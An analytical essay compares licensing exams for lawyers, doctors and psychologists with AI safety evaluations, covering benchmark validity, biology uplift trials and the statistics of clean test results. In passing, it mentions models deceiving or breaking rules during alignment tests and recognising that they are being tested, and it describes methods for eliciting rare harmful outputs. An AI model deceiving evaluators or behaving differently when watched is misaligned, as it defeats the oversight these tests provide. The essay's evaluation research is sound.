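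Researchers try to deal with these problems by matching similar doctors and adjusting for how ill their patients are. Margolis and colleagues also describe two studies that came closer to an experiment by using a policy change to compare doctors of similar ages, only some of whom had to keep their certification up to date. Doctors under the requirement cost Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, $167 less per patient per year with no loss of quality. Women who had not previously had a mammogram were 8.5% more likely to get one if their internist was under the requirement. These studies give better grounds for a causal claim about keeping certification current, but they don't show whether an exam's passing score separates competent doctors from incompetent ones.

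The Quebec study partly concerns licensing itself, so it bears more directly on a minimum standard. Wenghofer and Boulet (2022), in *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice*, review it along with other research on Canada's two licensing exams. One was a written test of knowledge and decision-making, and the other was a practical test in which examiners watched candidates at a series of stations. All but one of the studies linked higher scores to better results on measures such as asthma care, prescribing and complaints, and the link was still there seven to ten years later. Boulet had been interim director of assessment at the council that ran the exams.

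The most informative of these studies looked at complaints to regulators. Doctors with scores in the lowest quarter had more complaints that required investigation. Low marks for communication in the practical exam were associated with complaints about communication, but marks for problem-solving were not. If the reason were that high scorers worked in better hospitals, we would expect good marks of either kind to be associated with fewer complaints. The pattern suggests that the communication score measured something patients notice. However, neither exam predicted complaints about professionalism.

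Wenghofer and Boulet still say that this research can't establish whether those who pass are safe to practise, because people who fail have no patients and none of the outcomes separates safe doctors from unsafe ones. The research does indirectly support a minimum standard, because if doctors who barely passed do worse than those who passed comfortably, people just below the passing score would probably have done worse still. But if care improves steadily with the score, the studies give no reason to set the passing score at any particular point.

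Margolis and colleagues report that Kane is sceptical about correlations for a different reason. A correlation between exam scores and, say, complaints is useful only if complaints are a good measure of practice, and that claim needs its own validity argument.

Archer and colleagues asked the broader question of whether patients fare better because a country has a licensing exam. The UK's medical regulator commissioned their systematic review while planning such an exam. They searched for work published between 2005 and April 2015, considered only countries comparable to the UK, and left out specialist exams, which excluded the comparisons of certified and uncertified doctors. Of the 73 papers they included, only 24 contained evidence about validity. They found correlations between scores and some patient outcomes and complaints, but no study that compared patients before and after a country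 introduced an exam, or that used a country without one as a control.

Even if low scorers are worse doctors, the exam may not protect patients from them. Archer and colleagues cite the objection that nearly everyone who takes the US medical licensing exam eventually passes. An exam that excludes very few people can't prevent much harm by keeping people out, although it may make candidates study and schools teach what it tests. When a test of clinical skills was added to the US exam, more than a third of the medical educators who answered a survey reported changes to their curriculum.

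### The dispute over the psychologists' exam

Psychologists have disagreed about how much evidence an exam needs before states use it to refuse licences. Candidates in the US and Canada take the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP), which the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) owns. For a long time, the exam tested only knowledge. In 2015 ASPPB announced plans to add a second part to test skills, and ASPPB (2023) describes the two parts together as a comprehensive assessment of competency.

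In *The Enhanced Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology* (2020), Callahan, Bell and colleagues argued that states should wait. They praised ASPPB for surveying psychologists about their work and writing questions to match. But ASPPB had not reported whether the questions distinguished the six competencies they covered. It also had no plans to check whether scores agreed with other assessments of clinical competence, or whether Part 2 added anything to Part 1. According to Callahan and colleagues, ASPPB did not think it had a duty to establish whether the exam was appropriate for its intended use. They accepted that others could share this work, but wanted it done before anyone's career depended on the exam.

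They did not demand proof that scores predict later misconduct. They agreed with ASPPB that such proof would be difficult to get without following psychologists through their careers. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on rejecting Kane's view of prediction.

A high expected pass rate doesn't show that a licensing exam is redundant, because a minimum screen exists to catch the few who fall short. ASPPB had said that about 95% of those who pass Part 1 would probably pass Part 2 as well, and Callahan and colleagues inferred that one of the two exams was probably redundant. At that rate, Part 2 would stop about 50 of every 1,000 people who passed Part 1. Its value depends on whether those 50 would have harmed clients, and the 95% figure doesn't measure that.

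Critics of the exam had a stronger argument about fairness. Among 4,892 candidates in one large state, 38.5% of Black candidates failed the existing exam on their first attempt, compared with 14% of white candidates. This gap doesn't prove that the exam is biased, since unequal schooling can produce real differences in knowledge. But a state that rejects people at such different rates needs good evidence that the exam measures something necessary for the work.

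Turner and colleagues defended ASPPB in a 2021 reply. In their rejoinder, *Inviting ASPPB to address systemic bias and racism*, Callahan, Bell and colleagues (2021) objected that the reply defended only the exam's content. They added that ASPPB had already conceded that Part 2 measures knowledge of skills and not the skills themselves. A psychologist who can choose the right response to a suicidal client from a list may be unable to carry it out in a session. Two years later, ASPPB still wrote that the exam lets licensing authorities evaluate "practical skills", a stronger claim that needs more evidence.

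The dispute ended without a test of that claim. ASPPB paused its plan to make Part 2 compulsory after fierce resistance, as Psychotherapy Notes reported in *ASPPB gives up on requiring Psychology licensing boards to use the EPPP Part 2*. Opponents had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, and several states were looking into an alternative exam. ASPPB then began to redesign the whole exam. In *Update on Changes to the EPPP*, ASPPB's chief executive, Burnetti-Atwell, announced a new analysis of the competencies psychologists need and said the resulting plan for the exam would provide its "validity foundation". This is again evidence about the exam's content, the one kind of evidence the critics had accepted from the start.

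### Can a minimum standard be proved wrong?

The claim that a licensing exam sets only a minimum standard can become an excuse for a poor exam. If licensed lawyers often let their clients down, examiners can reply that passing never guaranteed good practice. If scores are unrelated to later success, they can reply that the exam isn't meant to predict it. Nobody can find out whether the people who failed would have made good lawyers, because they aren't allowed to practise. This defence alone could keep even an exam on an irrelevant subject, such as heraldry, as a requirement for practising law.

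*Building a Better Bar* similarly objects that nobody can know whether the bar exam measures minimum competence or is just an artificial barrier, because the profession has never agreed on an evidence-based definition of that competence. Callahan and colleagues had the same kind of worry about Part 2 of the EPPP. ASPPB had variously called it a test of skills, of knowledge and skills, and of applied knowledge, which made it hard to say what finding would show that the exam had failed.

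Measurement experts reply that a modest claim needs less evidence but still needs some. Kane wants examiners to state exactly what they conclude from a score and to defend every inference leading to that conclusion. The heraldry exam would fail at extrapolation, because no honest panel could connect heraldry with a new lawyer's work. Other exams can fail at an earlier inference, if graders disagree or if a second version would pass different people.

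This answers the objection for scoring and generalization, where examiners collect data that could prove them wrong. It is less convincing for extrapolation, where the main evidence is practitioners' opinion. Most practitioners passed the exam themselves, and established ones can gain from keeping competitors out. Margolis and colleagues acknowledge that critics have long compared licensing to medieval guilds for this reason.

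If a competency is necessary for good practice, people who practise well must have it. Examiners could therefore test whether the competencies an exam covers are necessary by giving it to practitioners whose work is demonstrably good and seeing how many fail. They would have to choose people who had not qualified by passing that same exam, such as lawyers who came through supervised practice, and allow for specialists who have forgotten what they no longer use. If many good practitioners still failed, the exam would be testing for something that practice doesn't require.

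A high number of failures can also discredit an exam. Puerto Rico joined ASPPB on condition that candidates could take the EPPP in Spanish. According to Callahan and colleagues, so many people failed the translated exam that the territory ran short of psychologists. Its legislators found that ASPPB had rushed the translation and not validated it enough, and they repealed the law behind it. ASPPB then withdrew the Spanish version. The failures put the burden of proof on those defending the exam, though they didn't by themselves prove that the candidates were competent.

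Examiners can also check whether people who clearly lack the required competence pass. When researchers did this with the original EPPP, people with doctorates in psychology scored highest on average, followed by master's graduates and then undergraduates, as expected. Callahan and colleagues suggest trying Part 2 on people with doctorates in unrelated subjects such as engineering. If engineers passed as often as psychologists, the exam would be useless as a screen.

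Their other suggestion, to pay censured psychologists to take Part 2, would be a less decisive test. If the psychologists passed, ASPPB could fairly say that they knew what to do and chose not to do it, so the competency could still be necessary but not sufficient. Their passing would count against the exam only if state boards had censured them for ignorance.

The most direct evidence would come from dropping an exam and seeing what happens. Canada has stopped holding the practical half of its medical licensing exam, the half that graded communication. Wenghofer and Boulet warn that new doctors may now communicate less well and attract more complaints, and they propose comparing doctors who took the exam with those who did not. If complaints about communication don't rise, and medical schools and hospitals haven't stepped in to teach and test the skill, it will be hard to argue that the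 exam protected patients from doctors who communicate badly.

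## Where the comparison with licensing exams holds and where it fails

A model's pass on a dangerous-capability evaluation is weaker evidence than a lawyer's pass on the bar exam. The lawyer passes by answering enough legal questions correctly, which demonstrates an ability, while the model passes by failing to demonstrate one.

Passing an exam without knowing the material is much harder than failing it despite knowing the material. Someone who guesses at 200 questions with four options each will get about 50 right, give or take about six, and has practically no chance of reaching the 130 needed for a passing score of 65%. But a candidate who knows the law can fail because of illness, and a model that knows virology can fail because it refused to answer, ran out of time or had poor tools.

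Bar examiners can't be sure why a candidate failed, just as AI developers can't be sure why a model failed to do a dangerous task. But examiners respond cautiously, by withholding the licence, and if they are wrong, a competent person loses some months and sits the exam again. An AI developer responds to a model's failure by dropping one objection to its release, so if the developer is wrong, any harm falls on the public. As evidence, an exam pass is most like a flag in an AI evaluation, because a flagged model has actually done the task.

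In one respect, a test for dangerous abilities in an AI model is meant to support a stronger conclusion than a licensing exam. A lawyer who passes the exam may still do bad work, because knowing contract law is necessary for good legal work but doesn't guarantee it. If a model couldn't help to make a pathogen, it couldn't cause that kind of harm however badly it or its users behaved, because the harm requires the ability. But it is difficult to establish that a model lacks the ability.

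### Alignment evaluations and the character check

American states also check the character and fitness of people who want to practise law. Kane describes this as a way to weed out clear risks. The authorities look for facts such as a felony or a lie about something significant. They don't try to identify people of especially good character or expect to predict anyone's conduct accurately. The Pennsylvania Board of Law Examiners, for example, looks further into an application if it finds academic misconduct, neglected student loans or false statements, including omissions of relevant facts.

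Alignment evaluations work much like licensing exams. Testers look for deception or rule-breaking, and a serious case counts heavily against the model. If they find none, they know only that the model did nothing disqualifying during the tests, which isn't enough to show that it is trustworthy.

Bar authorities have better records than alignment testers. An applicant's history covers years of ordinary life, during much of which the applicant wasn't thinking about the bar, and the authorities can compare the applicant's account with reports from schools and other sources. Alignment testers mostly invent the situations in which they observe models, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The nearest equivalent to a life history is a record of real use, such as the internal coding tasks on which OpenAI based its simulation for GPT-6 Astra. Such a record is short, the developer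 holds nearly all of it, and it may not apply to the next model, which is trained differently.

Developers also tend to report alignment results as rates. Astra, for example, seriously misbehaved about half as often as its predecessor. That is an improvement, but a bar authority wouldn't admit an applicant because they lied half as often as last year's applicants. An alignment evaluation can work as a character check only if the developer says in advance what conduct would disqualify a model.

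Resembling the bar's character check doesn't give alignment evaluations much credibility. Bar authorities reject very few applicants on character grounds, and critics complain that nobody has shown the check protects the public.

### What surrounds the exam

Kane can claim so little for the bar exam because other requirements address other dangers. The exam is meant only to keep out people who lack basic competence, because a separate character check is meant to keep out those who are dishonest or unfit. A developer who wants to claim equally little for a safety evaluation needs other checks for the dangers it doesn't cover.

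Law schools assess students over several years, with many teachers and many kinds of work, including projects that take months. AI models undergo no real equivalent. Training a model also takes a long time, but the developer acts as law school, examiner and licensing authority at once, because it chooses the material, runs most of the tests and decides on release. Outside testers provide only some independence.

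Supervised practice has a closer counterpart in AI, since developers use new models internally before release and Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to users it has vetted. As with trainee lawyers, though, this early work rarely includes the high-risk tasks. A company's programmers are unlikely to ask their coding agent to help make a pathogen, so months of trouble-free internal use are good evidence about whether the agent deletes files it shouldn't, but almost no evidence about whether it would help someone build a weapon.

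AI testers have two advantages over bar examiners. They can watch a model do tens of thousands of tasks, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers can also keep studying a flagged model under controlled conditions, whereas a state can't let people who failed the bar exam represent clients in order to study how they perform.

A licence also has a limited scope. Passing the bar doesn't entitle anyone to perform surgery, but people use the same general-purpose model for legal questions, medical questions and programming. Developers can narrow a model's uses with classifiers and terms of use, or by building a product that does only one thing, such as sorting emails. No exam could sample everything people will ask a general chatbot to do.

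Discipline boards can suspend lawyers who harm their clients. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model even faster, unless it has published the weights. But an incompetent lawyer harms only their own clients, while every copy of a model has the same flaw. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that companies can build one tested component into many applications, so one unsupported assumption leads to the same failure repeatedly.

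Examiners can also assume a lot because the candidate is human. Someone who can analyse a contract dispute on paper can almost certainly follow a conversation and will have roughly the same abilities next week. A model's measured ability can change suddenly when somebody writes better tools for it, as Google's Naptime team did for GPT-4 Turbo. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, add that it is unclear how language models arrive at their answers and whether the process resembles human thought. They argue that researchers shouldn't simply give models tests designed for people.

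### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Because developers can take so little for granted, they depend more on the tests themselves. Three studies from 2026 examine public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with prompts written in advance, such as a list of familiar jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new variants of known risks, and only two look for dangers that nobody has anticipated. About two-thirds use a single exchange with the model, although real conversations can become harmful gradually. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as trends more than precise measurements, but the imbalance toward known risks is too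 large for a few misjudgements to matter.

Most of the benchmarks (79%) report simple pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Self-harm came up in 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content in 5.93%. By the formula, about one in every 91,000 requests of any kind would be a self-harm request that the model fails to refuse, and about one in 111 would be a request for sexual content that it fails to refuse. That is about an 800-fold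 difference. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content that doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use. This can't be right if risk means how often failures happen, since by their own formula a 2.2% failure rate on self-harm requests works out to only one failure in 91,000 requests of all kinds. The suggestion is more plausible if risk means the variety of failures, because real users will find some that no benchmark contains.

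A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, then dropped eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems. They reasoned that tests of the same thing should rank the models similarly, and that tests of different things should agree less. Safety benchmarks often didn't fit this pattern, and rankings on different tests of refusal, or of bias, frequently had correlations that were near zero or negative.

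When Desai and colleagues considered benchmarks' scoring format and concept together, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by another language model and all others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. When models are ranked by BBQ accuracy, the ranking agrees better with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. This matters for release decisions because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report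 for a new commercial model.

Desai and colleagues are careful about the weak correlations because bias may not be a single thing, in which case two good tests of it could disagree. Their method also doesn't separate out general ability, which could raise scores on many tests at once. Some benchmarks did well. For example, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, clearly measured something different from reasoning or knowledge.

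HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether the four benchmarks that concern harmful requests measure a single tendency to refuse them. Three were too easy for the researchers to tell, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Such high pass rates would be acceptable in a minimum screen if the few failures were the ones it should catch, but they make the scores useless for comparing these models. The fourth benchmark, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, so the researchers could study it in detail, using results from 81 models on 398 items.

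If one tendency explained all the answers, a single number for each model should predict fairly well which items it passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. Their best predictions using one number per model had an error of 0.322 on their measure. Using three numbers per model, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text and requests for copyrighted material, reduced the error to 0.258. This result may not hold for other groups of models, but it means that two models with the same score can behave quite differently.

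HarmBench has 56 items on chemical and biological harm and 100 on copyright. A model that helped with all 56 chemical and biological items and refused everything else would score 86%, well above the average. The bar exam has the same weakness, since a candidate can pass it while knowing no contract law. But every part of the bar exam is about law, whereas HarmBench combines subjects as different as biological harm and copyright.

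These studies mostly cover refusal, bias and similar behaviour. They don't examine the tests for weapons and cyberattacks on which developers base their most important decisions, and Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that needed more than one exchange. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of an agent benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Bar examiners, by contrast, train their graders to mark consistently and check that they do.

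Caban also argues that such losses multiply. If task design preserves 70% of what a test should measure, simulated users 80% and grading 75%, only 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem. In five widely used benchmark set-ups, Caban could measure the losses from task design and simulated users, but not the loss from grading. Caban's useful warning is that good grading can't make up for a badly designed task.

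### Kane's framework applied to AI

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's framework to AI benchmarks. They ask researchers to state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They divide the route from score to decision into five inferences. Applied to a clean result on a set of biology questions, these would be:

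| Inference | What the developer concludes | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would also do badly on new questions of the same kind | There were too few questions |
| Extrapolation | It would do badly on other tests of the same ability | Another format brings out more |
| Conceptualization | It can't give the kind of help that makes a weapon possible | The questions omit an important kind of help |
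| Predictability | Nobody could get much more out of it | The testers tried too few methods |
| Decision | The company may release it | A mistake would be too costly |

Benchmarks are often useful for comparing models even when their absolute scores don't carry over to new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking helps identify the best model, but it doesn't help much with a capability threshold, where the developer has to know whether a model's ability has reached a certain level.

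Their other case, from sociology, looks more like a clean result. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used records on 4,242 families to predict how children's lives had turned out by age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that these scores would show such outcomes to be unpredictable only if the teams had tried a wide enough range of methods on enough data, and if the records had included everything relevant. Later interviews with families showed that the records lacked relevant information. One girl had better grades than predicted because of a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey didn't cover.

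A developer who infers from failed attempts that a model can't do something faces the same problem, usually with far fewer than 160 independent teams. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor. The equivalent conclusion about a model is that these testers, with these tools, didn't get it to do the task.

Reynolds identifies a further problem, which arises when different people support different inferences. Suppose one study shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another shows that a law firm's lawyers produce accurate memos with a research tool built on that model. Each study may be sound. Together they still don't show that a good score on the questions leads to good memos, because the second study would have come out the same whatever the first had found. In Reynolds's notation,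 where Warr(C) means that there is enough support for inference C:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if two inferences are each supported, chaining them may not be. Reynolds recommends checking whether the studies supporting them concern the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Even when these match, the studies may share data or assumptions, and an error in those would affect both.

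Reynolds admits that Kane would not disagree, since a complete validity argument would already include the assumptions that connect its parts. But a bar exam usually has one organisation responsible for the whole argument. The evidence about an AI model comes from its developer, outside testers, academics and the companies that use it, and often nobody checks that the pieces fit. Reynolds mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. When researchers tested the tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

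The same mistake is easy to make with biological risk. Suppose a new model is scored on virology questions, and an older trial found that beginners got little help from AI in the laboratory. Together, these results do not show that the new model is safe for beginners to use, because the trial tested a different system and measured a different outcome.

### When tests overstate the danger

One such trial shows that extrapolation can also go wrong in the other direction. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76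 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers and belonged to a generation that was already beating experts on biology benchmarks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

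AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure measures accuracy on written problems rather than success at a laboratory bench, so it isn't directly comparable with the laboratory result. Still, a prediction of the laboratory result based on the written one would have greatly overestimated how much AI helped. The models alone also often scored higher than the novices using them, so users don't get the full benefit of the ability that a benchmark measures.

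The laboratory trial produced a clean but rather weak result. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

It is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One step of the work required no manual skill, only the right choice of materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but only 29 used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Much of what looked like a lack of manual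 skill was therefore bad advice from the models, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Developers still use studies that involve no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection used the result to help judge how much risk releasing Beam would add, but acknowledged that the trial did not test laboratory skill and that the result was not statistically significant. Leaving out the laboratory probably exaggerates what beginners could achieve. Having few participants makes it easy to miss a real difference between the models, and there is no reason to think that these two errors cancel out.

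### Which parts of the licensing argument transfer

Kane's advice to keep claims modest and to defend each one applies fully to AI safety evaluations, but the argument from content applies only in part. Lawyers can say which competencies a lawyer needs, and biologists can say which abilities would matter most to someone making a weapon. The biologists' judgement is a good reason to test for those abilities and to act when a model is flagged, but it is not evidence that a particular model lacks them. A licensing candidate's correct answers show that the competence is there, whereas a clean result on a safety evaluation doesn't similarly show that an ability is absent.

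Passing a licensing exam is meant to show minimum competence, but a model that fails a task in a dangerous-capability evaluation hasn't shown any minimum level of safety. Tests of safeguards are closer to an exam, because a model that refuses a harmful request has done what its developer wants. The result still covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

Kane's limited claim for the licensing exam is also easier to accept because schools, character checks and discipline boards exist to deal with other risks. A developer can fairly call its evaluation only a minimum screen, but it then has to show what protects the public from the risks the evaluation didn't cover.

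## How much a clean result can show

Suppose a developer sends a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and the model refuses all of them. The developer can calculate how often the model might give a harmful answer and still have a good chance of passing, but can't conclude that the model never gives one.

### Zero harmful answers

Let p be the model's true rate of harmful answers, meaning the share it would give over an endless supply of similar requests, and let n be the number of requests in the test. The model has a chance of 1 − p of answering any one request harmlessly. If the requests are independent, like separate tosses of a coin, its chance of answering all of them harmlessly is:

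(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a true rate of 1 in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 comes out clean 59% of the time. Kaur calculates the chance of a clean result for tests of several sizes:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
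|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so the two right-hand columns are for tests far bigger than usual.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the true rate. By convention, statisticians use the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, which they find by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174.

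Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. A surgeon who has done 100 of these operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%, so the record offers little reassurance.

The rule is based only on the number of cases examined. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In AI testing, another program often grades the answers. If that program misses half of the harmful answers, a clean result on AdvBench is compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to 1.15%, twice the usual bound.

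The true rate may be far below the upper bound, so the bound shouldn't be read as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when drug companies apply the rule to side effects never seen in trials, the effects can look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the bound as a cautious estimate can also distort decisions. Suppose one model gives no harmful answers to 520 requests and another gives none to 100. Their upper bounds are about 0.6% and 3%, but it would be a mistake to treat the second model as five times as dangerous.

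### How far the odds move

The probability that a model is safe depends partly on what people had reason to believe before the test, so the rule of three doesn't give it. Kaur therefore asks how much a clean result should change their minds. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p with the hypothesis that it gives them at half that rate, a factor chosen because developers often claim improvements of about that size.

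If the model has the worrying rate, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has the lower rate, the chance is (1 − p/2)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying rate:

odds after the test = odds before the test × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The fraction in brackets is slightly less than 1, so each harmless answer slightly lowers the odds of the worrying rate. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result on 520 requests is 59%, compared with 77% at the lower rate, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now lower the chance of the worrying one from 50% to 44%.

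Setting the ratio to a chosen target and solving for n gives the number of requests needed. Kaur's results include these:

| What a clean result should achieve | Worrying rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

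If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on AdvBench shifts the odds more than tenfold. At 1 in 10,000, a tenfold shift takes about 46,000 requests. If a developer can run at most 100,000 requests, a clean result can't halve the odds once the worrying rate falls below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that if help with weapons is that rare, developers should stop building bigger test sets for it and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that it is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

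These figures depend heavily on which rates we compare. If the alternative to a rate of 1 in 100 is a model that never gives a harmful answer, it takes 230 harmless answers to shift the odds tenfold, compared with 458 if the alternative is half that rate. If the alternative is 0.9 in 100, it takes about 2,280. Half the worrying rate may also be too high to accept. A model that helps with a pathogen once in 20,000 requests is better than one that does so once in 10,000, but few people would want to release either.

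A model with the lower rate of 1 in 200 has only about a 10% chance of giving 458 harmless answers in a row. But even with one harmful answer, a test that long can still favour the lower rate. With 520 requests and a worrying rate of 1 in 100, a clean result cuts the odds that the model has the worrying rate rather than the lower one by a factor of about 14, and a result with one harmful answer cuts them by a factor of about 7.

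Kaur correctly finds that, for a test of AdvBench's size, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the worrying rate is above about 1 in 750. This is less striking than it sounds, because at a worrying rate of 1 in 100 both results favour the safer hypothesis. For rare harms, the two results point in opposite directions, and the harmful answer is much stronger evidence. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the worrying rate is the true one, while a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%.

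Comparing two models takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose an older model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and its successor gives them half as often. A developer would need about 3,700 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench, the chance would be 23%.

### What mistakes cost

Whether a tenfold shift is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, as it did in the example of the 1,000 models. If releasing an unsafe model does L times the damage of delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a clean result has to bring the ratio down to

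1 / (L × odds before the test)

If a false pass is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the ratio must be 1/100 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 requests if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Higher stakes add relatively few requests. If a false pass is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the developer needs 1,372 requests to test for a worrying rate of 1 in 100, only half as many again as at the lower stakes. Evidence from independent requests multiplies, so each further 458 or so cuts the odds of that rate by another factor of 100. If the harm is ten times rarer, though, the developer needs ten times as many requests. Catastrophic harms are difficult to test for mainly because they may be so rare, and less because they are so severe.

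The starting odds are harder to agree on than the arithmetic. With a cost ratio of 100 and a worrying rate of 1 in 100, someone who starts at 9 to 1 that the model is safe would need 478 harmless answers, while someone who starts at 9 to 1 that it is unsafe would need 1,351. If a developer publishes its cost ratio and starting odds, outsiders can at least see which of the two they dispute.

### Reaching rarer harms

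Kaur leaves open whether better methods could find rare harms with fewer trials. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) offer a method that partly does this. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request many times and then answer it harmfully. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

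To avoid asking the model the same question so many times, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of it, made by altering its internal activity while it runs. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method matched the results of repeatedly asking the original model with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

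However, each estimate applies to one exact wording, and harmless changes in wording sometimes shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. The tester also needs access to the model's internals and could overlook a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

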